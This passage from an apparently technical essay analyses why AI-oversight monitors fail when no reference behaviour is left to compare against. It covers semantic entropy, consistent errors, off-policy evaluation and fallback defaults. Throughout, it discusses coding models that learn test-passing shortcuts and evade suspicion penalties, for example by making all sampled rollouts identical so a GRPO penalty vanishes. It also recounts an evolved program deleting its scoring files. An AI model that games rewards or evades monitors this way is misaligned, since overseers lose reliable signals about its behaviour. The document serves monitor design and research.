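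Standardising would have made the fault harder to spot. With no constant in the denominator, differences of a billionth would have become penalties of up to 2.65, and the log would have looked like a working monitor's.

### Entropy over sampled answers

To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers to a question and use a language model or a smaller classifier to compare them. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. The score is the entropy of the groups:

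H = −sum over groups of [share of answers in the group × log(share)]

If ten answers split five, three and two, H is 1.03. It reaches its maximum of log(10), or 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning, and falls to zero when all ten agree. (This version uses simple counts. Farquhar and colleagues also have one that weights answers by the probability the model gives them.)

Semantic entropy is used to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and G12D on the next. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that treats every change of wording as a different answer.

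*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.871 for semantic entropy in detecting a small model's mistakes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On the paper's own synthetic arithmetic problems, a simple measure of question difficulty did just as well as semantic entropy, so a high AUROC there was no evidence that sampling added anything. On GSM8K, semantic entropy did much better than the difficulty measure.

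For code, someone has to choose when two programs count as having the same meaning. Suppose four of eight programs return 6 for every input and the other four add up the list. Grouping them by their result on the visible test gives one group and an entropy of zero, because all eight return 6. Grouping them by their result on `[4, 5]` gives two groups and an entropy of 0.69. But if all eight programs return 6 for every input, or all eight add up the list, both groupings give an entropy of zero.

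Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors from those a model makes consistently because of false training data or in pursuit of a reward, and write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". A shortcut that training has made universal is therefore outside the method's stated scope. This limitation is more serious when more of a model's errors are consistent.

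### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan and colleagues measured the gap directly by comparing errors that vary between samples with errors that repeat in all fifteen. For each kind of error they built a test set with equal numbers of errors and matched it with the same number of correct answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
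|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| That probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The pattern for semantic entropy holds for all four models and both question sets tested, with AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones.

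Much of that collapse follows from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected cases in which every sample agreed and then tested a detector that measures disagreement. If every repeated error had an entropy of exactly zero, no error could outscore a correct answer, and the only credit would come from ties, which count as half. The AUROC would equal half the share of correct answers that also had zero entropy. A score of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the correct answers did. (The detector drew its own ten samples, so some repeated errors probably had a little entropy, which would explain the values slightly above 0.5.)

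The other detectors are better evidence, because none of them measures agreement between samples. All of them did worse on repeated errors, including the probe, which had access to the model's internal activations. A repeated error seems to resemble a correct answer inside the model as well as in its output.

Adding a second model recovered part of the loss. Tan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-14B on each question with Llama's answer, trained another probe on Qwen's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on trivia questions and tested on science questions, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The second model processes each answer once and generates no text, so this takes much less compute than drawing more samples.

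Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to different models tending to repeat different errors. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. The second model's greater knowledge probably accounts for some of the gain too. When they tested several second models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model worked best with all the weight on its own probe and none on the smaller model's. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also helped, raising AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, even though its probe alone was slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's.

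That 9.6% may not carry over to shortcuts in code. Two models may misremember different facts because they learned from different text. But if developers trained both with a reward for passing the same visible test, that reward would encourage both to return 6.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors persist as models grow, but models of different sizes also differ in other ways. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) kept the weights fixed by comparing the same Qwen3 model with and without a chain of thought. It did this for two model sizes on five sets of maths and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per problem.

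Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. For n wrong answers to one problem, that chance is

sum over distinct wrong answers of [count × (count − 1)] ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

If six attempts are wrong, four of them giving 12 and two giving 15, the chance that two picked at random give the same answer is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.47. This chance rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was switched on, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A model that is right more often also makes its errors on a different set of problems, so Althoubi repeated the test on problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

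Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, though the remaining wrong answers are harder to catch by disagreement. The net effect on agreement as a warning signal was small. For the smaller model on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. The entropy of the eight sampled answers, averaged over the five question sets, scored between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model Althoubi tested, so these models still varied their answers enough for the signal to work overall.

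But high agreement can be misleading on hard questions. Althoubi cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on graduate-level science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is approximate because students submitted the runs separately and didn't record the exact model version.

### How often tuning leaves a single meaning

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers from each model to every question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and counted how often all ten fell into one group. This does not require judging which answers are correct. Liu compared models before and after the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That tuning often begins with worked examples and continues with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

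| Model | Stage | Questions with one meaning | Average number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Before tuning | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | After all tuning | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Zephyr | Before tuning | 0% | 9.28 |
| | After worked examples | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 | Before tuning | 0% | 9.46 |
| | After worked examples | 0% | 9.02 |
| | After DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

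Two other tuned models, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. Rates among tuned models therefore range from 0.5% to 28.5%, and the developer's training recipe seems to matter far more than whether a model was tuned at all. In the Tülu 3 models, the average number of meanings even rose slightly in the last stage.

Liu names DPO as the main cause, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from 200 questions, so Zephyr's 4.0% is eight questions and the 1.5% before DPO is three. Zephyr's average number of meanings fell by almost the same amount in each stage (0.64 and 0.63). Qwen3-14B, which lost the most variety, has no public version from between the stages, so nobody outside its developer can tell which stage caused the loss.

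The percentages also depend heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. The table groups them by how many letter pairs they share, which is a crude test. On all 790 questions, letter overlap gives a single meaning for 40%, while comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) gives 79%. On the 200 questions where letter overlap gives 28.5%, the original method for semantic entropy, which uses classifiers to test whether answers imply each other, gives only 6% to 9%.

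Liu argues that comparing embeddings reveals sameness that comparing letters does not, and cites a second embedding model that found a single meaning for 92% of questions, compared with 78% for the first. But the numbers of meanings the two models found for each question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu counts this as independent confirmation, though it is at least as compatible with both models' thresholds being too loose. However, the correlation is bound to be low when nearly every question falls into one group.

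The single-meaning rate also depends on answer length. Liu stopped most answers after 40 tokens, which left them little room to diverge. On 50 questions, the rate for tuned Qwen3-14B fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. The untuned model stayed near zero at every length, so the two models still differ, but at 200 tokens the difference comes from four questions.

Ten matching answers don't prove that the alternatives are gone. A model that gives its favourite answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row on 35% of attempts. Liu's rates of matching answers fell only from 46% with three samples to 40% with ten, whereas a 90% favourite would have gone from 73% to 35%. This suggests that the answers were more concentrated than in the 90% example. Part of this stability may come from the grouping method, which merges two dissimilar answers if a chain of intermediate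 ones links them, because more samples make such a chain more likely. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, helped only a little. At a temperature of 1.5, 38% of a set of 50 questions still got answers with only one meaning.

Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.500 on the single-meaning questions. This holds for any model or subject, because every answer scores zero and so every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie. The empirical finding is the share of questions that have a single meaning, which for the same tuned model ranges from roughly one in sixteen to most of them, depending on how the answers are grouped.

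TruthfulQA is also close to a worst case, because its questions target misconceptions that a model may have learned from many sources and will repeat with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on this set for semantic entropy with the standard test of mutual implication. Probes on the models' activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790 comes from question sets that don't single out misconceptions.

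### What is left in the token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a monitor can measure uncertainty within one answer instead of comparing several. Token entropy is the entropy of these probabilities at each position, averaged over the answer. It can be positive even when every sampled answer has the same meaning.

On Liu's single-meaning questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.5 for a constant score. It still misranked about two in five pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Over all 790 questions, it reached 0.599, compared with 0.548 for semantic entropy. Small differences between detectors deserve little weight, because the correctness labels came from a small language model that agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time on a sample. On GSM8K, token entropy reached 0.724, but counting the tokens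 in the answer reached 0.849.

Liu also reports that Zephyr kept 66% of its token entropy through tuning, which fell from 1.175 to 0.776 on average. This is the main evidence for the idea that tuning removes variety between answers faster than hesitation within them. However, Zephyr's answers all had the same meaning on only 4% of questions. Liu gives no matching before-and-after figures for Qwen3-14B, the model that lost most of its variety, so how much token entropy survives a severe collapse is still unknown.

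Althoubi's results are a further reason for caution. Within a single model, the AUROC of entropy at the answer tokens ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across question sets. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability of the answer, another token-level signal, went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A threshold set in one mode would therefore have been more likely to flag correct answers than wrong ones in the other.

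*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes the reverse of Liu's case. A model with 0.5 billion parameters chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The samples must have come from different settings, such as a higher temperature or another prompt, because if the model gave D a probability above 0.999, the chance that three of five samples would differ from it is about one in a hundred million. The two kinds of entropy are comparable only if the monitor computes both under the same conditions.

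The coding model's token probabilities contain information that eight samples do not. Suppose S is 22,000 times as likely as G, as in the KL example with a reward gap of 1, and the programs diverge at a single token. Eight rollouts will almost certainly all be shortcuts, but a developer who knows where to look can still read the small probability the model assigns to the token that begins a general solution. The average entropy over the whole answer would hide it, because the choice between S and G adds about 0.0005 at that one token, while ordinary choices of wording in Zephyr's answers contribute an average of 0.776 per token.

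## What positivity says about missing comparisons

A music service may have a year of data on the songs its recommender played and want to know how listeners would have responded to a different recommender. Off-policy evaluation, a branch of statistics, estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) lists recommendation engines, advertising platforms and clinical decision support as typical uses. Trying a new policy on real people in these fields can be costly or risky.

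The same mathematics applies to a monitor that needs a comparison. The logging policy, which produced the data, is the current coding model. The target policy, whose average score one wants to know, is a reference mixture, meaning a set of behaviours in fixed proportions whose average suspicion counts as normal. If the monitor scores general solutions (G) at 0.1 and shortcuts (S) at 0.9, an even mixture of the two averages 0.5, and a policy that averages 0.9 is 0.4 above normal. A developer who has only the current model's rollouts has to estimate that 0.5 from them.

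### Reweighting the rollouts

If the target policy produces an output more often than the logging policy does, that output should count for more in the average. Its importance weight is

weight(y) = target(y) ÷ logging(y)

where both probabilities are for the same problem. The inverse-propensity estimator multiplies each rollout's score by its weight and averages the results. ("Propensity" is the statisticians' word for the logging policy's probability of an output.)

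Suppose the current model writes G 20% of the time and S 80% of the time. The weight of G is 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5, and the weight of S is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. For ten rollouts with two general solutions and eight shortcuts, the estimate is

(2 × 2.5 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.625 × 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.5

This is the right answer, although the ten rollouts themselves average 0.74.

The method requires positivity, which means the logging policy must give a non-zero probability to everything the target policy may do. Overlap is the degree to which the two policies share likely behaviour. A model that writes G once in a million rollouts satisfies positivity but has very poor overlap with the half-and-half mixture.

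### Missing behaviour counts as zero

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove what the estimator does when positivity fails. A rollout y turns up with probability logging(y), so the expected value of the estimate is

sum over outputs with logging(y) > 0 of logging(y) × [target(y) ÷ logging(y)] × score(y)

The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves target(y) × score(y) summed over the outputs that the logging policy can produce. The true average is the same sum over all outputs. Subtracting the second from the first gives

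bias = −sum over outputs with logging(y) = 0 of target(y) × score(y)

Across many problems, the bias is the average of this quantity. More data does not reduce it. The estimate is the same as if every missing output had scored zero. Sachdeva and colleagues make this point about the inverse propensity score (IPS): "IPS is inherently imputing reward 0."

The reward scale determines whether that zero makes the estimate too low or too high. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible reward. A good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the logging policy never produces 60% of the bad policy's outputs, the estimator may rank the bad policy higher even with unlimited data. In the worst case, all of those missing outputs earn −1 and contribute −0.6 to the bad policy's average of −0.7. Replacing those rewards with zeros raises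 the bad policy's estimate to −0.1, the same as the good policy's average.

A suspicion score is the same scale with the sign reversed, so zero is again the best result. A developer might use last month's rollouts to estimate how suspicious a new version of the coding model is. If 60% of the new version's outputs are a kind of shortcut that the old version never wrote, the estimator counts them all as zero suspicion.

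Sachdeva and colleagues call the missing share (60% here) the support divergence. They show that choosing among policies with these estimates can cause a loss as large as the support divergence times the full range of the reward. The relevant divergence is that of the candidate with the most missing outputs, so one poorly covered candidate is enough to cause the problem. They also tested the effect of the scale by shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. The shift did not change which actions were better, but policies trained with the plain estimator became much worse.

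### One reference mixture, several answers

Suppose the coding model now writes only S. The weight of S is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5, so the plain estimate of the reference average is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, compared with a true value of 0.5. The error is small only because G's real score, 0.1, is close to the zero that the estimator uses instead.

Many practitioners prefer a self-normalised version, which divides the plain estimate by the mean weight. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, explain that this usually makes estimates vary much less from one dataset to another. If positivity holds, the expected mean weight is 1, so the division does little harm in a large sample. In this example the mean weight is 0.5, so the self-normalised estimate is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. The estimate looks normal because it matches the policy's own average.

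The self-normalised estimate correctly gives the average score of only the part of the reference mixture that the current model still produces, which here is S. A monitor that subtracts the mean of a group of rollouts, like Zhou and Tao's, gets the same 0.9 more directly.

A third option is to report a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the target's average into a part that the data can determine and a part that they can't. Here, the data determine the 0.45 from S. The rest is G's 0.5 share of the mixture times its unknown score, which must lie between 0 and 1. The reference average is therefore between 0.45, if G scores 0, and 0.95, if G scores 1. Statisticians call these worst-case limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

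The same calculations for a model that writes only G give the second column below.

| | Model writes only S | Model writes only G |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own average | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| True reference average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain estimate | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

The plain estimate does much worse in the second column, where the suspicious behaviour is missing. It makes an honest model look slightly more suspicious than the reference, although the model is really 0.4 below it. The self-normalised estimate gives a difference of zero for both models.

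Only the bounds show how much is unknown. Their width is 0.5 in both columns, which is the missing share of the mixture times the range of the score. For the model that writes only S, they run from 0.05 below the reference to 0.45 above it. This model could plausibly be normal by the monitor's standards. It would be if the monitor gave G about the same score as S, as Zhou and Tao's language-model judge did. Rollouts that are all S cannot be used to distinguish that useless judge from a monitor that would have given G a score of 0.1.

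### When the behaviour is rare but possible

If the model writes G with probability 0.001, positivity holds and the plain estimator is correct on average. The weight of G is 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500, while the weight of S is still about 0.5. A batch of 1,000 rollouts contains one general solution on average, but about 37% of such batches contain none (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

A developer who sees only the estimate needs some way to know which kind of batch it came from. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size. Jeunen and colleagues describe it as the number of independent samples from the target policy that would be as informative as the weighted ones. A common formula for it is

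effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The other candidate is the mean weight. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its expected value equals 1 minus the support divergence. The proof is the one above without the scores. The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of target(y) over the outputs that the logging policy can produce. That sum is 1 under positivity.

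| General solutions in the batch | Chance | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate | Effective sample size | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.3 | 2.00 |

The effective sample size is at its highest possible value in the one batch that contains no information about G. It falls to 4 when a single general solution appears, although both estimates are then correct. The formula depends only on how uneven the weights are. Doubling or halving every weight leaves the result unchanged, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. A batch of 1,000 shortcuts that each weigh 0.5 therefore has the same effective sample size as a batch of 1,000 in which every weight is 1, as happens when the current model and the reference are the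 same policy.

Jeunen and colleagues discuss flaws in this formula, including that it doesn't use the scores, and try alternatives. One uses only the largest weight, and another multiplies each weight by the size of its score. Both still rescale the weights to add up to 1, so both give 1,000 for the batch with no G when all shortcuts score 0.9. Jeunen and colleagues use the effective sample size to widen confidence intervals when data are scarce. Their correction would count the batch with one G as about 750 observations and the batch with none as the full 1,000.

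The mean weight is the more useful alarm because it keeps the information that rescaling removes. A value of 0.5 means that the rollouts represent only half of the reference mixture. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, credit London and Joachims with proposing the mean weight as a check on logged data, since it should be 1 for any target policy.

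The mean weight is a noisy warning sign when a behaviour is this rare. The standard deviation of a single weight is about 16, so the mean of 1,000 weights has a standard error of 0.5. A reading of 0.5 is therefore only one standard error below 1, and the batch with two general solutions is one standard error above it. A developer would need about 25,000 rollouts to reduce the standard error to 0.1. Sachdeva and colleagues offer a guarantee that does not rely on the weights following a normal curve, but it is far too cautious to help here, because it would require about 184 million rollouts for 95% confidence of being within 0.1.

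The noise also can't be detected from a batch that lacks G, because all 1,000 weights are equal and a standard error computed from them is zero. A developer has to work out the real uncertainty from the model's probabilities.

### Never and hardly ever

A behaviour can be absent from a batch because the policy cannot produce it, which is a structural violation of positivity, or by chance, which is a chance violation. *Positivity* (2022) calls these two cases deterministic and stochastic positivity, and relates them to identifiability and estimability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, and estimable if the available data can. The reference average is not identifiable when G has probability zero. It is identifiable when G has probability 0.001, but a batch with no G is a poor basis for estimating it.

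More sampling fixes only a chance violation. With 5,000 rollouts instead of 1,000, the probability of seeing no G falls from 37% to 0.7%, and over many batches the mean weight approaches 1. If the violation is structural, the mean weight stays at 0.5 however many rollouts the developer draws. The developer can't tell the two apart from a single batch. Seeing no G in 1,000 rollouts is compatible with a probability of zero and, at the usual 95% level, with any probability up to about 0.3%.

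The last step of a language model's computation gives every possible token a positive probability, so no program is strictly impossible. But software that draws text from a model often discards tokens whose probability is below some cut-off, which turns a rare behaviour into an impossible one. Sachdeva and colleagues created missing support for their experiments in the same way, by setting every probability below 0.01 to zero. With that cut-off, a general solution that begins with a token of probability 0.001 would never appear.

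Chance violations can also bias estimates without widening their error bars. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, warn that sparse data can increase bias "with or without an increase in variance". In the batch with no G, which is an extreme case, every weighted score is 0.45, so the estimate appears to have no uncertainty.

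Petersen and colleagues suggest checking for this with a parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits a model of how the data arose, generates many artificial datasets from it, and measures how far the estimates are from the model's known answer. Resampling the original batch would not work, because if the batch has no general solutions, the resamples won't either. For the coding model with G at 0.001, the self-normalised estimate averages 0.61 over all possible batches of 1,000, while the true value is 0.5. The plain estimate averages exactly 0.5, but it is never more precise than the table above suggests.

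Petersen and colleagues describe the available responses to missing data as a trade-off, in which the analyst moves away from the original question to one that can be answered with the data. A self-normalised estimate makes this move automatically, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone that the question has changed.

### Narrower bounds from extra assumptions

Manski bounds assume only that scores stay within their range. Khan and colleagues narrow them by assuming that an action's average score changes smoothly from one situation to a similar one. They put a limit, L, on how fast it can change:

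|score on problem 1 − score on problem 2| ≤ L × distance between the problems

Suppose the coding model writes only S on one problem but still writes G on a similar problem at a distance of 0.2, where G scores 0.1. If L is 1, G's score on the first problem can be at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The upper bound on the reference average then falls from 0.95 to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, so the model's score of 0.9 is at least 0.3 above the reference average. The Manski bounds were too wide to support this conclusion.

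If several problems still have general solutions, each one gives its own bounds, and the tightest bounds apply. Khan and colleagues prove that these bounds approach the narrowest that the smoothness assumption allows as data accumulate.

They tried the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page from 2009. The site had chosen its featured articles at random, so they could check their results against visits with every combination of visitor and article. They kept only the visits that fitted a policy which never showed certain articles to certain visitors, and used these to estimate the click rates of policies that would show them. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked overlap, depending on the target policy. With L at 1, the bounds were 91.5% narrower than Manski's in the easiest case and 73.5% narrower in the hardest. A statistical model's predictions alone overestimated the click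 rates.

The bounds will probably narrow less for a suspicion monitor than for clicks on a news page. Click rates on a news page are a few per cent, but Manski bounds allow for every visitor clicking on the missing articles, and much of the narrowing may come from ruling out such extremes. Suspicion scores can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so a missing score of 0.9 is plausible.

The weak point is the choice of L. Data from problems where the model still writes G can show that a proposed L is too low, but not that it is high enough for the problems where G is missing. Even showing that L is too low may take a lot of data. On a yeast protein dataset, Khan and colleagues found that a limit of 2 was consistent with practically all samples of up to 5,000 observations but with only about 11% of samples of 10,000.

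They therefore advise against fixing L in advance and suggest asking how large it could be before the conclusion fails. In the coding example, G's upper limit is 0.1 + 0.2 × L, so the reference average could reach 0.9 only if L were at least 4. A developer can then consider whether G's suspicion score could really change by 0.8 between two problems that similar. The answer depends on how the developer measures similarity. Khan and colleagues warn that most points are far apart in spaces with very many dimensions, which makes the bounds loose, and descriptions of programming problems may well form such a space.

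A stronger assumption can replace the range with a single number. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) study logging policies that always make the same choice in the same situation. They compare actions near the boundary where the policy switches between them, and assume that the average difference in score is the same everywhere. If S beat G by 0.8 near that boundary, the missing G would score 0.1 on a problem where S scores 0.9. If the difference varies, the estimate is valid only near the boundary.

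Both approaches need the model to write G on at least some problems. Once G has disappeared from every problem, there are no nearby scores to extrapolate from and no boundary to compare across, so only the Manski bounds remain.

### Where monitors differ from logged data

Most work on off-policy evaluation concerns a choice from a limited list, such as which of twenty articles to show. A program is a sequence of hundreds of tokens, and its importance weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two policies compound. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two policies' probabilities typically differ by about 10% on each token. For programs of 200 tokens, 1,000 rollouts give about as much information as 135 samples from the target policy. For programs of 1,000 tokens, matching a single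 sample takes about 22,000 rollouts. Tamano notes more generally that overlap can deteriorate rapidly in high-dimensional settings.

Weights for whole texts are therefore of little use unless the texts are short or the policies nearly identical. A developer can instead sort outputs into kinds, such as G and S, and weight the kinds. The model does not directly give the probability of a kind, because countless programs count as general solutions, so the developer has to estimate it by counting rollouts. If k of n rollouts are of some kind, its estimated probability is k ÷ n, its weight is the target's share divided by k ÷ n, and its k rollouts together contribute the target's share to the mean. The mean weight then equals the combined share, in the reference mixture, of the kinds that appear in the batch. In the table above, it would be 0.5 for the batch with no G and 1 for all the others,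 without the noise.

Estimating logging probabilities from overall frequencies can hide missing behaviours. In their analysis of recommender systems, Jeunen and London prove that the expected mean weight under such estimates is 1 even when the logging policy relied on information that the analyst ignores. Suppose the coding model always writes G on easy problems and S on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Pooled over all problems, G and S each make up half the rollouts, and every weight is 1, as is the mean. But one of the two behaviours is missing on every problem, and the mean weight is 0.5 when the probabilities are estimated separately for each problem.

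The error can reverse a conclusion. In Jeunen and London's simulation, one item appeals moderately to everyone (a reward of 0.7), while a second appeals strongly to a minority (1.0) and not at all to the rest. The logging policy shows the second item mostly to people who like it. With two million observations, the estimator with pooled frequencies rated the second item as the better choice for everyone, unless the logging policy was close to random. A coding monitor that pools across problems could make the same kind of mistake if G gets a low suspicion score only on the easy problems where the model still writes it.

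A developer who has kept an earlier copy of the model can often run it on the same problem and score the result, which makes importance weights unnecessary. A hospital or a music service can't go back and apply a different policy to last year's patients or listeners. But new samples restore the comparison only if they come from a policy that still produces the missing behaviour. Zhou and Tao generate the comparisons for their SCL monitor on demand, using the policy as it stands before that training step. If that policy writes only S, the new samples will also be S, and drawing more of them will not restore the missing half of the mixture.

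A regenerated G may also get a different score from one that the current model would have written. Off-policy evaluation assumes that a score depends on the problem and the output, whichever policy produced it. That holds for held-out tests, but not for SCL, which measures how readily the current policy arrives at the same final code, or for a probe that reads the current model's activations. An old general solution or an old shortcut might score low on SCL just because the current model would no longer write it.

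The largest difference is that training can change the scores themselves. A song's appeal does not fall because a recommender plays it more, or at least not by design, whereas a policy under a monitor penalty is rewarded for lowering its outputs' scores. Jeunen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. One of Zhou and Tao's SCL runs ended with a mix of shortcuts and programs that passed all the tests, so a check on the mean weight, pooled over problems, would have found nothing missing. Yet its median suspicion score was zero, the same as in the two SCL runs that ended mostly in shortcuts. These runs all used a very weak KL penalty (β of 0.0001), a setting in which earlier work often found that policies evaded monitors, so the result may be less common elsewhere. Still, it shows that having examples of every behaviour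 is not enough if the monitor no longer scores them differently.

A penalty also affects which behaviour goes missing. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that logging policies tend to avoid actions with low rewards, so the gaps in the data are mostly among bad actions. When a monitor penalty works as intended, training removes the outputs with the highest suspicion scores. An assumed score of zero is most wrong for these outputs. In the half-and-half mixture, losing S lowers the plain estimate by 0.45, compared with only 0.05 for losing G.

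## Choosing a fallback when there is nothing to compare

When a monitor's reference behaviour is missing, the program that computes its score needs a fallback. A developer can compare fallbacks by asking four questions about each one. What assumption about the unseen behaviour does it rely on? Does it tend to miss problems or to cause false alarms? Can a reader tell its output from a measurement? If training uses the score, what does a policy gain by triggering the fallback?

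| Fallback | Assumption about the unseen behaviour | Usual error | Looks like a measurement? | Gain for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report zero | It would make no difference | Missed problems | Yes | Escapes the penalty |
| Report maximum suspicion | The worst is true | False alarms | Yes, unless flagged | None |
| Keep the last value | Nothing has changed | Either, growing with time | Yes | Freezes a good score |
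| Extrapolate with a model | It resembles what the model has seen | Either | Yes | Can exploit the model's errors |
| Drop the case | The remaining cases are typical | Missed problems | Yes, unless the number dropped is shown | Escapes on that case |
| Confine the policy | It may be bad, so it must not become more common | Too little improvement | Changes the policy, not the score | None |
| Report an interval | Any possible score | No clear answer | No | Depends on which end training uses |
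| Abstain and hand over | None | Delayed work | No | None, if training stops |

The entries for zero and maximum suspicion apply when the fallback replaces the monitor's final reading. They can reverse when the fallback replaces only the missing part of the calculation.

### Where the zero goes

In the coding example, an even mixture of general solutions (G, at 0.1) and shortcuts (S, at 0.9) gives a reference average of 0.5. Suppose the monitor reports the policy's average minus the reference average and raises an alarm when the difference reaches +0.20. If the policy writes only general solutions or only shortcuts, the monitor needs a score for the missing kind.

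| Score given to the missing behaviour | Reading if the policy writes only S | Reading if it writes only G |
|---|---|---|
| Its true score | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0 | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Same as the behaviour still present | 0 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | −0.05 to +0.45 | −0.45 to +0.05 |

For the policy that writes only S, scoring the unseen G as 0 triggers the alarm, while scoring G like S removes the alarm. Maximum suspicion makes a policy that always cheats look slightly better than the reference here, although it sounds like the cautious choice. The interval includes both positive and negative differences.

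Zero is a cautious default for the reference average here because the program subtracts that average, so a lower value makes the policy look worse. Setting the whole difference to zero, as Zhou and Tao's program does for a uniform group, removes the alarm. A developer therefore has to check where a default enters the formula, and with which sign, before calling it cautious.

Zhou and Tao's SCL monitor uses both kinds of default. It gives an empty or unparseable program a score of 1, so that a policy can't escape the penalty by writing unreadable code. In a group of eight, one unreadable program gets a penalty of 2.65 if the other seven score 0. But if all eight are unreadable, the group is uniform and the penalty is zero. A separate format penalty of 0.5 doesn't help in that case, because GRPO cancels any penalty that the whole group shares. At most about 3% of the final rollouts in any run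 had format problems, so this gap probably had little effect on their results.

An optimiser can find such gaps without planning to. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and artificial creatures, includes a case from GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving many variants and keeping the most successful. In some experiments, a variant's score depended on how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. One variant deleted the files. The scoring function then had nothing to compare against and gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others. A coding model can get a similar benefit without touching any files, by making its eight rollouts alike.

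### Empty results in server monitoring

Engineers who monitor servers also have to choose what happens when there is nothing to compare. Prometheus, a widely used open-source tool, collects measurements from servers and checks them against alert rules. It stores each measurement as a time series with labels, such as the type of operation. *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus* (Volz, 2023) explains that the series for an operation usually starts only when that operation first happens. Until then, a query for its rate returns an empty result instead of zero. If an alert rule's query returns an empty result, Prometheus raises no alert.

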